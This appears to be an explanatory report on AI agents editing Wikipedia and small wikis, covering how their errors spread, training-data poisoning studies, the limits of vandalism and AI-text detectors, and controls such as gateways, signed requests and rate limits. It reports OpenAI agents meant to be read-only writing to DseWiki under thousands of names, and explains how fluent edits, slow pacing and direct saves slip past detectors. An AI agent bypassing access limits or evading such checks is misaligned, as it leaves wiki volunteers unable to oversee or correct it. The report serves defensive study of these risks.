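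Fixing the error on every page depends on somebody finding its cause. An editor who corrects one town's population and takes the mistake for a slip has no reason to check the hundreds of other towns with the same mistake. One curious editor may be enough to find the cause on a busy wiki, but the error may stay for years on a quiet one.

Agents' errors are also harder to clean up than those of older bots. A simple bot repeats the same sentence with different names and numbers, so a search for the shared wording finds every page. An agent may word each page differently. An editor can still work from the list of an account's contributions, but not if the edits are spread across many accounts, as those by OpenAI's agents were on DseWiki. If people have since built on the faulty text, a script that restores the old version would delete their work too.

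### Lsjbot and Volapük Wikipedia

Programs were creating Wikipedia articles by the million well before language models. Lsjbot, written by the Swedish Wikipedian Sverker Johansson, mostly produced short articles on species and on places such as rivers and mountains. In 2014 it could make 10,000 articles a day, the same number as in the worked example above. By January 2019 it had created about 9.5 million, two-thirds of them in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

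Johansson's bot had made more than 24 million of the 29.5 million edits to Cebuano Wikipedia by early 2020, and none of the ten most active editors was a person. Comparing two articles there is hardly an independent check, since the same program probably wrote both. The bot no longer creates articles in Swedish or in Waray, another Philippine language. Johansson said that opinion had shifted among Swedish editors and that Waray editors could not agree.

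Critics thought the articles lacked substance. Johansson replied that without the bot, Wikipedia would mainly reflect the interests of the young, white men who write most of it. He had a point, since human editors also share biases, and a program that covers every river in a database does not favour particular rivers. But it repeats any error or omission in the database.

Volapük Wikipedia shows how long a clean-up can take even when everyone knows which program wrote the articles. Volapük is a nineteenth-century constructed language with perhaps 200 speakers. In 2007 Sérgio Meira used a bot to copy information about towns in France, Italy and the United States into sentences he had translated in advance. The encyclopaedia grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 in November. Meira hoped the sudden growth would attract people to the language.

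Other Wikipedians proposed closing the edition, and then proposed removing all the bot's articles, but both proposals failed. Volunteers had deleted most of these articles by 2022, about 15 years after the bot made them. In November 2026 the edition had about 58,000 articles.

By then the text had influenced the language. Volapük Wikipedia is one of the largest works written in Volapük in the past century, and enthusiasts consult it on usage. It has affected which new words they adopt, particularly for places, and deleting an article does not undo that.

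Both bots filled in fixed sentences from data, so their mistakes were easy to recognise as a group. They could get a river's length wrong but not invent a legend about it. An agent built on a language model can make both kinds of mistake on any subject.

### Machine translation in small languages

Wikipedia editions in small languages have few people who can tell whether a text is any good. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. People who didn't speak the language produced most of the text with translation software, according to *Greenland*, Eurac Research's account of the language's position in society. The grammar was faulty, some words meant nothing and some statements were absurd. When Kenneth Wehr set out to save the edition, he found that much of it looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't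 know the language.

Greenlandic Wikipedia's single active administrator knew the language from academic study and deleted machine-made nonsense, but had no community to share the work. A Wikimedia review concluded that the edition should close and that any remaining content should move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. One reason was the risk of harm to the language. Earlier translation programs had already produced nonsense, and AI tools made the problem worse. The edition would have had almost no editors even without AI tools.

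Other editions have similar problems. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know the sites well, but their figures are estimates rather than counts.

The "doom spiral" in that headline is a feedback loop. For some languages, Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of text online, so developers use it to train translation software. If much of that text is bad machine translation, the next program learns from the mistakes, and people may use that program to write more articles. Diff describes the same risk for Seediq. The mechanism is plausible, but neither account measures how much it has worsened any model.

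### Copies in other languages, databases and search answers

A false statement in English Wikipedia can reach other editions by translation, because translation software reproduces the error even when it translates perfectly. Wikimedia's own translation service supports 200 languages, according to Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026).

Human translators catch some of these errors. The Open Knowledge Association, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI tools, examined 119 of its translations in late 2025. The association's founder reports in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publishing. About a quarter of their corrections fixed weaknesses already in the original articles, which an unsupervised agent might well have copied. Roughly 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

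The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours an article. The figures come from the organisation whose work was being examined, and they leave out any errors its translators missed. OSnews' *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted a number of paid translators after finding that AI translations had added errors to articles.

Facts can also spread through Wikidata without anyone translating a sentence. Volunteers and bots copy dates, populations and other facts from Wikipedia articles into Wikidata, and many language editions fill their information boxes from it automatically. If an agent puts a wrong birth year in an article and a bot copies it to Wikidata, the year can appear in several languages within hours. Correcting the Wikidata entry corrects every box that uses it, but not sentences that editors have typed into articles.

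Search engines and chatbots then repeat text from these pages. Someone who checks a fact by asking a chatbot, reading a search engine's summary and opening the Portuguese article may have consulted the same edit three times.

### Snapshots and training data

Developers have often trained language models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are complete copies that Wikimedia publishes at regular intervals. If a page contains a false edit when Wikimedia copies it, the snapshot includes that edit.

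In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated how well an attacker could time edits to appear in Wikipedia's snapshots. English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. The researchers made no such edits, which they considered unethical. Instead, they worked out the timing from earlier snapshots and used 18 months of edit records to measure how quickly volunteers reverted changes. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit.

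Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a Wikipedia snapshot. They called this conservative because it allowed only one attempt per article and made cautious assumptions about timing. But it left out blocks and limits on editing speed, which would probably stop anyone trying to change hundreds of thousands of pages. The estimate is best read as a measure of a weakness in 2021 and 2022, not as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone would corrupt. They told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested copying pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators had time to revert malicious ones.

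An agent's accidental errors occur at random times relative to Wikipedia's snapshots. With two snapshots a month, an error that lasts an hour has about a 1 in 365 chance of being in one, while an error that lasts three weeks is certain to be. How long an accidental error goes unnoticed therefore matters far more than the snapshot schedule. This puts small editions at a disadvantage. Carlini and colleagues found them generally more exposed than the English edition, and noted that text collections in other languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

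Researchers generally used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as collections grew. Wikipedia, for example, supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger collection.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The largest had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up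 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The experiment by Souly and colleagues shows that a larger collection does not necessarily dilute a small number of bad documents, but it doesn't show that 250 false articles would teach a model a false claim. The trigger phrase had no other meaning, so nothing in the clean text contradicted what the 250 documents taught. A wrong date for the French Revolution would compete with thousands of correct ones, but an agent's errors about an obscure village might have little competition, especially if the agent had also written most of what is online about the village. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and it is an inference from how the experiment worked. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, so later correct text may help.

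### Why a revert does not recall copies

Wikipedia's software keeps no list of the people and programs that have copied a page, so it cannot notify them when an editor reverts a false edit. Each copy stays wrong until its owner or software replaces it.

| Where the false statement is | When it is corrected |
|---|---|
| The original Wikipedia article | As soon as an editor reverts the edit |
| Information boxes that use Wikidata | When someone corrects the Wikidata entry |
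| A translated article | When an editor of that language edition notices |
| A search engine's or chatbot's stored copy | When the program next fetches the page |
| A published snapshot | Never, although the next snapshot should have the corrected text |
| A language model trained on the snapshot | Perhaps when the developer trains it further or replaces it |

Bulk correction has the same limit. A script can repair 10,000 articles on one wiki in a day, but the only other places in the table that its operator can edit are Wikidata and perhaps some of the other language editions. A chatbot that looks up the current page will soon give the corrected answer, but one that relies on its training may keep giving the old answer.

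A copied error can return to Wikipedia after editors revert it. If a journalist takes a false date from Wikipedia before the revert, the newspaper article becomes a published source for that date. An editor who later finds the article can restore the false date in good faith, with a citation that looks independent.

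## Why an agent's false edits are harder to detect than vandalism

The longer a false statement stays on Wikipedia, the more people and programs can copy it. Volunteers and software remove most vandalism quickly, but the software relies on signs that an editor is careless or malicious, such as an insult or a blanked page. An AI agent that misreads a source leaves few of these signs, because it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

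Most of the evidence about AI-written text comes from people who pasted a chatbot's output into articles, because researchers have had few confirmed agents to study. An agent built on the same model would probably write similar text, and a person would be even less likely to read it before publication.

### How software finds vandalism

Vandals' writing style often reveals them. *Wiki Vandalysis* describes an early detector that counted repeated letters, repeated words, capitalised words and runs of exclamation marks. The detector also counted how many of a page's previous 5,000 edits were vandalism, because some articles, such as the one on Michael Jackson, attract far more vandalism than others.

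ClueBot NG, the best-known program of this kind, has worked on English Wikipedia since 2010. It learned from examples which words and other features are typical of vandalism, and a neural network combines these features into a score for each new edit. ClueBot NG automatically reverts the worst-scoring edits and warns the editors who made them. A 2013 study estimated that vandalism would stay in articles twice as long on average without ClueBot NG.

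Wikimedia's scoring models mostly help patrollers choose which edits to open first. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on edits from the first half of 2022 in 47 languages to predict whether other editors will revert an edit. Separate language models score the text an edit inserts, removes or changes, and the final score also depends on the size of the change and who made it. In one example, somebody added "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to the article on balaclavas and described the change as "grammar". The inserted sentence was among the strongest influences on that edit's score.

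Across all edits, the most influential feature was whether the editor had registered. The researchers measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen reverted edit a worse score than one that nobody reverted. A rule that flagged every unregistered editor scored 75%, where guessing would score 50%. ORES, Wikimedia's older system, scored 84% and the new model 88%. Much of the models' performance therefore comes from information about who made an edit.

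Another model compares features such as the number of references, images and links before and after an edit, according to Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*. It also uses the account's age, number of earlier edits and user groups. Because it doesn't analyse the words, it can work in any language.

The number of edits these models flag depends on the threshold. AutoModerator, a Wikimedia program that reverts edits without human approval, acts by default only if the estimated probability of a revert is above 99%. Wikimedia aimed for a false positive rate of about 15% in the filters that highlight edits for patrollers, a rate that is acceptable only because a person makes the final decision. When Trokhymovych and colleagues set their best model to catch three-quarters of the edits that people later reverted, only 28% of its flags were correct.

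### The same signals in an agent's edit

Suppose an agent adds a sentence to an article about a lighthouse, giving 1934 as the year it got a new lamp. The sentence cites a local history that gives the year as 1931.

When an agent makes a sentence false by changing one digit, the wording contains no insults, words in all capitals or spelling mistakes, and it matches the tone of the sentences around it. A model that scores inserted text therefore has no basis for giving the false sentence a worse score than the correct one.

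The account's history may still give a warning when an agent is newly registered, because a short record counts against an editor in the scoring models. After a few months of harmless edits, the agent's record counts in its favour. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since an agent that gets most of its edits right builds up a good record.

A vandal's script that changes dozens of pages a minute is easy to spot because of its speed. An agent can work at a person's pace, as TomWikiAssist apparently did, and an operator who wants to edit only a few articles has no reason to run it faster. An agent that updated thousands of pages in an afternoon would be much easier to notice.

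The size of the change doesn't help to identify a false edit either. Vandals may delete a whole page or paste in a long block of nonsense, whereas adding one sentence with a reference is ordinary. If the agent had instead changed the year in an existing sentence, the edit would have been the same size as a correction.

Adding a citation to a false edit probably improves its score in a vandalism-detection model. A model that counts references before and after an edit records the extra one without checking whether the source supports the claim. The features that help the model detect vandalism can therefore favour a well-formatted false edit.

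An agent routinely finds a relevant book and formats the reference, which vandals rarely bother to do, and it can do this for hundreds of articles. An error made by a person who misread a local history would be just as hard to catch as an agent's.

Wikimedia's two newer models also had little chance to learn what machine-written text looks like. They were trained on edits made in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The researchers left out bots' edits because they were interested in changes made by people.

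These scores mostly don't apply to new articles. Wikimedia advises against using its language-independent model on the first version of a page, and AutoModerator skips new pages, according to its source code, published in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*. The scores matter most when an agent adds a sentence to an existing article, because they may determine whether anyone looks at the edit.

### Why checking takes longer than writing

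A reader can tell that an insult doesn't belong in an encyclopaedia without opening a source. To check a sentence that cites a local history for the date of a lighthouse's lamp, a volunteer has to find the history, which may be out of print or behind a paywall, then find the right page and read enough to be sure that the passage is about the same lamp. If the passage gives no date, the one in the sentence may still be right, so a careful volunteer will look for another source before deleting it. An agent can write the sentence and format its reference in seconds.

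A longer article makes the imbalance worse. If an agent writes one with 30 citations, three of which don't support the text, checking them all at ten minutes each would take five hours. A volunteer with less time might check five at random, but there is a 57% chance that all five would support the text. The volunteer could then reasonably conclude that the article was sound.

The best evidence about such citations comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, used Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, all created after ChatGPT's launch. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer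 of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but reports that only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, but a reader can't tell from the source. Most of the edits the staff eventually reverted had seemed acceptable at first glance. Repairing the articles probably took far longer than the participants had spent creating them. Even when the staff found faults in some of the worst articles and proposed deleting them, other editors objected to several of the proposals.

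Wiki Education didn't report the same check on the 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged, which limits the study. Newcomers who write their own text also attach sources to the wrong sentences, though it isn't known how often. But probably few of them write articles in which almost no citation supports its sentence.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Volunteers can't check every citation, so they need a way to choose which edits to check. Detectors such as Pangram estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, but they don't establish whether it is true.

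*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to estimate how much machine-written text was entering Wikipedia. The three Princeton University researchers collected 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and 2,965 from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was using language models to write. They set each detector to flag about 1% of the older articles, assuming that people had written all of them. GPTZero then flagged 5.36% of the new articles, and subtracting the 1% gave an estimate of 4.36%.

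The researchers called this a lower bound because they couldn't measure how many machine-written articles the detectors missed. The flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general. The researchers read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged and found eight that promoted an organisation, such as a winery, and eight that pushed a view on a divisive political subject. Three were openly declared translations, so a flag didn't always mean the editor had done something wrong.

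More recent figures cover only Wiki Education's participants. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of work Pangram flagged in its student programme rose until spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% by mid-2026. Wiki Education credits its training and the automatic emails it sends when Pangram flags an edit. The emails may well have worked, but Wiki Education says it has "no good way of assessing its false negatives", and some students may have learned to disguise machine-written text.

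The Princeton study examined whole articles. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on realistic editing tasks and found that detection is much harder when a model adds to a page that people wrote. Six language models wrote or continued a paragraph, summarised an article, or rewrote a biased passage in neutral language. In one experiment, four ready-made detectors had to distinguish text by OpenAI's GPT-4o from text by people. When the model had written a complete article from a one-line request, all four were right more than 93% of the time. On the editing tasks, they were right between 47% and 73% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

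Detectors that Quaremba and colleagues trained on these tasks did better, averaging about 80% to 92% on anything longer than a sentence, but only about 65% on single rewritten sentences. A detector trained on complete machine-written articles relied on superficial features such as heading marks, which a one-paragraph edit may not contain.

The models that generated the test passages are now old, and the study did not include Pangram. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a comparison of four detectors by Jabarian and Imas, who found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even when the text had been reworded by a "humaniser", a program designed to disguise machine-written prose. Other researchers ran Pangram on Wiki Education students' edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, and it correctly classified all of them as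 human.

Pangram seems to be good at detecting AI-generated text in complete passages of prose, but it has made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines. It also never flags the smallest corrections students make with Grammarly, a writing assistant. That is sensible for a corrected comma, but it suggests that Pangram would also fail to flag an agent's one-word change to a date.

### When most flags are wrong

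Even if a detector is accurate, many of its flags will be wrong when agents' edits are rare. Suppose that agents make 1,000 of 100,000 edits. A detector flags 80% of the agents' edits and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000. It flags 800 edits by agents and 990 by people, so only about 45% of its flags are right. If agents' text becomes harder to recognise and the detector catches only 30% of their edits, it still wrongly flags 990 edits by people, and only about 23% of its flags are right.

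| Agents' edits flagged | Other edits wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Agents' edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% | 200 |
| 30% | 1% | 300 | 990 | 23% | 700 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% | 200 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 99 | 75% | 700 |

A detector whose flags are right 45% of the time is still useful, because volunteers have to check only 1,790 edits instead of 100,000. But a program that reverted every flagged edit would undo more edits by people than by agents. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes the flags much more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of agent edits the detector misses.

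A correct flag also shows only that a machine probably wrote the text, so somebody still has to check the sources. At an hour for each edit, checking 1,790 flagged edits would take one person nearly a year of full-time work. Wiki Education avoids much of this work by removing flagged text from articles and asking the participant who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. This works only if there is a person who can be reached by email and replies.

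### The edit filters and the paste warning

English Wikipedia has added three tools since December 2025 that look for specific traces of a chatbot.

| Tool | In use since | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit filter for possible AI-generated text | 5 December 2025 | Known patterns in the text of an edit | Fluent text without those patterns |
| Edit filter for possible AI-sourced citations | 16 September 2026 | Signs that a chatbot supplied a citation | Whether the source supports the sentence |
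| Paste warning | 24 September 2026 | Hidden data from a major chatbot in text that someone pastes into the visual editor | Text that someone types, or that a program saves without pasting |

Some signs of chatbot use are obvious, such as a phrase presenting the finished article to the user. Others are easy to overlook, such as the chatbot's own name, which some chatbots add to the web addresses they supply. A filter can find that name even if the reference looks normal on the page. Volunteers can confirm these signs quickly because they don't have to read the source.

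The filters check edits on Wikipedia's servers, so they also cover an agent that saves a page directly through the software. The paste warning appears in the visual editor, which shows a page roughly as readers will see it, and an agent that sends its text straight to the server bypasses that editor. The warning is probably most useful to newcomers who don't know the rules. Wikimedia extended it to all other language editions on 8 October 2026.

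All three tools can miss an agent that produces clean text. If the agent finds a web page through an ordinary search, the page's address won't contain a chatbot's name, and the operator can easily have the agent remove leftover phrases. None of the tools would flag the lighthouse sentence if the agent had formatted it properly.

### How long well-written falsehoods last

Wikipedia had well-written false articles long before chatbots, and they show how long plausible text can survive. In 2016, Kumar, West and Leskovec studied known hoaxes, articles invented to deceive readers. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), they found that editors identified 90% of hoaxes within an hour of approving them, while about 1%, which were well written, lasted more than a year. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites the same study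 as finding that editors detected 92% within a day.

These figures imply that a hoax that survived its first hour had about an 80% chance of lasting the day and a 10% chance of lasting a year. Most of the protection came from people checking new pages early. Hoaxes also had fewer internal links and less traffic on average than genuine articles, so fewer people were likely to come across the ones that remained.

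A false statement in a genuine article can be even harder to notice, because everything around it may be correct. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory statements to the Wikipedia biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, and nobody noticed until September. The statements stayed on websites that copied Wikipedia for another three weeks. A person wrote them, so long-lasting errors are not unique to AI, but agents could add many more errors, though usually less dramatic ones.

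An error on a rarely read page can reach more readers than one on a popular page if it stays up longer. Suppose a vandal writes an insult in an article that gets 1,000 views a day, and someone removes it after five minutes. About three readers see it. If an agent puts a false date in an article that gets 20 views a day, about as many readers see it in the first four hours. If nobody notices the error for two years, the page gets 14,600 views in that time.

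Some of those views would come from programs, and many readers would never look at the date. A wrong date may also harm each reader less than a vicious lie about a living person. But people who read the false date have no reason to doubt it, unlike the insult, which the three people who see it will probably recognise as vandalism.

### Evidence that people can catch agents

Volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist within days, or at most weeks, of its first edits. Brooks and colleagues also found that most of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged already carried a warning from a volunteer or a bot, for example that they cited no sources. Experienced patrollers evidently notice some machine-written articles without a detector, at least when the articles are new.

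Agents can also reveal themselves through repetition. One user in the Princeton study created three machine-written articles about Albanian history in about 24 hours. Less than an hour before creating the third, the user changed the result of a related conflict on another page from "mixed results" to "victory". Editors later banned the account for using several identities. A single article might have passed as the work of an enthusiastic amateur, but the user's list of edits made the pattern clear. An agent that repeats the same formatting mistake or cites the same unsuitable website on every page leaves a similar pattern.

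This works best when someone already suspects the account. It helped little on DseWiki, where the agents used thousands of names and outsiders understood the posts only months later.

A language model can check a citation in seconds by opening the cited web page, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the sentence. Checking edits this way would remove much of the agent's advantage, and would probably catch the lighthouse error if the local history were online. Wiki Education wants such a tool for all of Wikipedia, but in mid-2026 it was still asking for ideas on how to build it.

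A checking model would still need access to books and paywalled articles, and it might make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the edit, as Grok may when it reviews its own suggestions. It could also wrongly flag a claim that its source supports indirectly, such as a total the editor calculated from two figures in the source. It would therefore be better suited to choosing which citations a volunteer opens than to reverting edits by itself.

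### The cases nobody has found

Agents that have been detected are probably easier to detect than agents in general. TomWikiAssist, for example, wrote new articles and told editors it was an AI agent. An agent that corrected dates in old articles and never answered messages would be less likely to appear in any report. How quickly patrollers caught TomWikiAssist therefore can't show how long a typical agent goes undetected.

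The older research has the same bias, because Kumar, West and Leskovec could measure how long a hoax lasted only if someone had exposed it. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection for training hoax detectors, compares 311 proven hoaxes with about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects. If one of those supposedly genuine articles is an undiscovered hoax, a detector trained on the collection will learn to classify it as genuine.

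Wikimedia's scoring models learn to identify bad edits from past reverts, so a false statement that nobody noticed becomes an example of a good edit. The models are therefore likely to be weakest on the kinds of error that human patrollers already miss.

The overlap between two detectors gives a rough idea of how much they both miss. In the Princeton study, GPTZero flagged 156 new English articles and Binoculars flagged 96. If about 29 of each were false alarms, as the 1% false-alarm setting suggests, GPTZero correctly flagged 127 and Binoculars 67. Both flagged 45, so GPTZero found about two-thirds of the articles Binoculars correctly flagged. If it also found two-thirds of all the machine-written articles, the sample contained about 189 of them, or 6.5%, compared with the published estimate of 4.36%.

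That calculation assumes the two detectors miss articles independently. They probably tend to miss the same ones, such as those a person has carefully revised, so the true number may be even higher.

Researchers could avoid this bias by checking a random sample of edits, including those nobody has flagged. If they checked every citation in 500 random edits and found no unsupported claims, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all edits contained one, which could still mean almost 600 in every 100,000.

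## Controls on agents that can edit

Volunteers will miss some of an agent's false edits however carefully they patrol, so it matters whether the agent can save those edits and how many it makes before someone stops it. The agent's developer and operator can act before any request reaches a website. The site can then identify the agent, limit its edits or remove them.

### What developers and operators can do

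An operator can make an agent read-only by sending its traffic through a gateway, a program that passes on requests to fetch pages and blocks requests that submit anything. This creates no work for volunteers, but the operator loses some useful functions because the agent can no longer log in to a site or fill in a form.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the agents that reached DseWiki to have read-only access, but the agents discovered they could still write to the wiki. A gateway usually tells reading from writing by the type of request, so it fails on any site that saves changes when it receives what looks like a read request. An agent may also find another service to send a request for it. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks OpenAI's agents meant to use its citation tool this way.

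If an agent has to write somewhere, its operator can block submissions to all sites except named ones. A retailer's price-comparison agent could then save its notes in the retailer's own files but not on a disused wiki. This control fails when the permission is too broad, since an agent with access to Wikipedia can edit a biography as easily as a practice page. It also doesn't stop an operator like Bryan Jacobs, who wanted his agent to edit Wikipedia and hadn't asked the site for permission.

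A log of every request lets the operator find all of an agent's edits later, even if the agent used thousands of account names. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It presumably used its own records to identify those organisations. A message in October would have been little use to DseWiki's moderator, who had been deleting pages in June. Logs help earlier only if someone reads them, or if a program raises an alarm when a read-only agent submits something.

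Finally, the operator can give each site a name and a contact address. Wikimedia already requires this of automated programs, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* sets out a plan to slow down and then block those that don't comply. Crossref, the DOI registry, instead offers faster access to people who supply an email address. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* describes a "polite" service that allows them ten requests a second for single records, compared with five for the general public. Giving a contact takes only a minute, but a dishonest operator can easily invent one.

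### Signed web requests

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to sign their requests. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

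The developer or operator creates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature, which only someone with the private key could have produced. The site can then recognise, slow down or block everything that arrives under that address.

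Meunier and Major point out that a valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The signing protocol is for honest programs that want sites to recognise them, and its use is optional. People's browsers don't normally sign requests, so an unsigned edit could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't use the protocol.

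The minimum signature also leaves edits exposed, because it covers the name of the site but not the page or the text that the agent sends. Anyone who copies a signed request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. In principle, someone could turn a signed request to read a page into an edit. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft doesn't require either.

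Large sites can check signatures themselves, while small ones would probably depend on a service that handles their traffic. Cloudflare already verifies signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol. If sites blocked unsigned programs, hobbyists who run small tools would have to learn to manage signing keys.

If OpenAI's agents had signed their posts on DseWiki, the moderator could have traced the posts to the company in early June. Researchers would not have needed to infer their source from server logs three months later.

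### Approval with a trial run

English Wikipedia's bot approval process requires operators to describe a task in advance and then test it on a small scale. Trials typically ran to 50 or 100 edits, according to a comment in *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archive of the policy's discussion page. Capping the number of edits limits the damage a bot can do during a trial, however fast it works.

Such a trial can easily miss an occasional error. If an agent gets 2% of its edits wrong and the errors are independent, a trial of 50 edits has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and a trial of 100 has a 13% chance. Errors with a shared cause are even easier to miss, because the trial may not include any page that triggers them. The operator may also switch to a new language model after the trial. Wikipedia's bot policy calls for discussion of larger changes to a bot, but a new model can behave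 differently even with the same instructions.

Some sites approve bots for narrower tasks. WikiTree, a collaborative family tree, requires permission before every new run, so a bot approved to correct "geneology" needs separate approval to correct "ancesty". This rule would suit a script better than an agent, whose main advantage is deciding what to do next.

Volunteers have to read the applications and watch the trials. Newcomers rarely qualify, because applicants need a record of good editing. Wikipedia's advice for bot operators, *Not ready to be a bot operator*, tells unsuccessful applicants to gain experience and reapply. The requirement seems fair, since someone who doesn't know Wikipedia's rules can't judge whether an agent is following them.

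Approval rules only restrain agents whose operators follow them. MediaWiki doesn't check for approval when an account saves an edit. The bot flag raises some technical limits, but an account without it can still edit as an ordinary user. An operator who skips the process loses little until a volunteer recognises the account as automated. Approval rules are even less effective when an agent edits as a by-product of another task, because its operator doesn't know it needs approval.

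The rule still gives administrators grounds to block an agent once someone notices it. But only honest operators take on the work of applying, and some of them will stop if approval is slow or almost never granted.

### Rate limits and the time until a stop

The number of bad edits an agent leaves before someone stops it depends on three things:

Expected bad edits = edits per hour × hours until detection × error rate

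This assumes that nobody corrects individual edits in the meantime and that the agent stops as soon as someone detects the problem.

| Speed | Time until detection | Error rate | Expected bad edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 edits an hour | 48 hours | 2% | About 58 |
| 10 edits a day | 48 hours | 2% | 0.4 |
| 10 edits a day | One year | 2% | 73 |
| 20 edits a minute | 48 hours | 2% | 1,152 |

The last speed is the usual maximum for a Wikipedia bot without special permission. Halving any one of the three factors halves the expected number of bad edits, but a site can set only the speed directly.

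The third row shows the main weakness of rate limits. An agent making ten edits a day needs 288 days to leave as many bad edits as the faster one leaves in two days, but an agent that slow may well go unnoticed that long. The formula also gives only an average, and the actual number can be far above or below it when errors share a cause.

In August 2008, an editor called Kaldari woke to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, and suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute. That limit would still have allowed 600 edits in two hours. A trial of 50 edits would have been much safer, because the bot would have stopped without anyone having to intervene.

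Wikimedia Phabricator's *Epic*, a planning page on the Foundation's public task tracker, describes three layers of limits. The first restricts requests from each network address, the second each user's requests across Wikimedia's programming interfaces, and the third particular actions, such as edits, so that volunteers can keep up with patrolling. Limits by network address are good at stopping a sudden flood of requests, but an operator with many computers can get round them. They can also affect everyone on a university campus or at an internet provider whose customers share a few addresses, a practice more common in poorer countries.

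Wikimedia announced new limits on requests to its programming interfaces (APIs) in March 2026, when around a third of these requests came from unidentified sources. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) describes low limits for anonymous requests, higher limits for identified ones, and an exemption for accounts with an approved bot flag. The exemption gives operators a reason to seek approval. However, a flag from any Wikimedia wiki exempts the account on all of them, so an operator could apply wherever approval is easiest.

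The new limits hinder volunteers. Sohom Datta objected on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, that the limits would slow tools people rely on for moderation. Another volunteer wrote there that every tool he had recommended in a 2024 talk on describing images had since become heavily limited. Wikimedia developers have also discussed separate limits for new and established accounts, which would protect experienced editors but cause newcomers to reach the limits sooner.

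Rate limits on reading, by contrast, are meant to keep servers running. They were due to be in place before the partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service in May, so they do not guarantee protection against overload. Infobae's *Wikipedia señala a agentes de OpenAI de generar textos irregulares* (2026) describes a review by the website FourWeekMBA, according to which the Foundation's technical report blamed "aggressive crawlers" without naming an operator.

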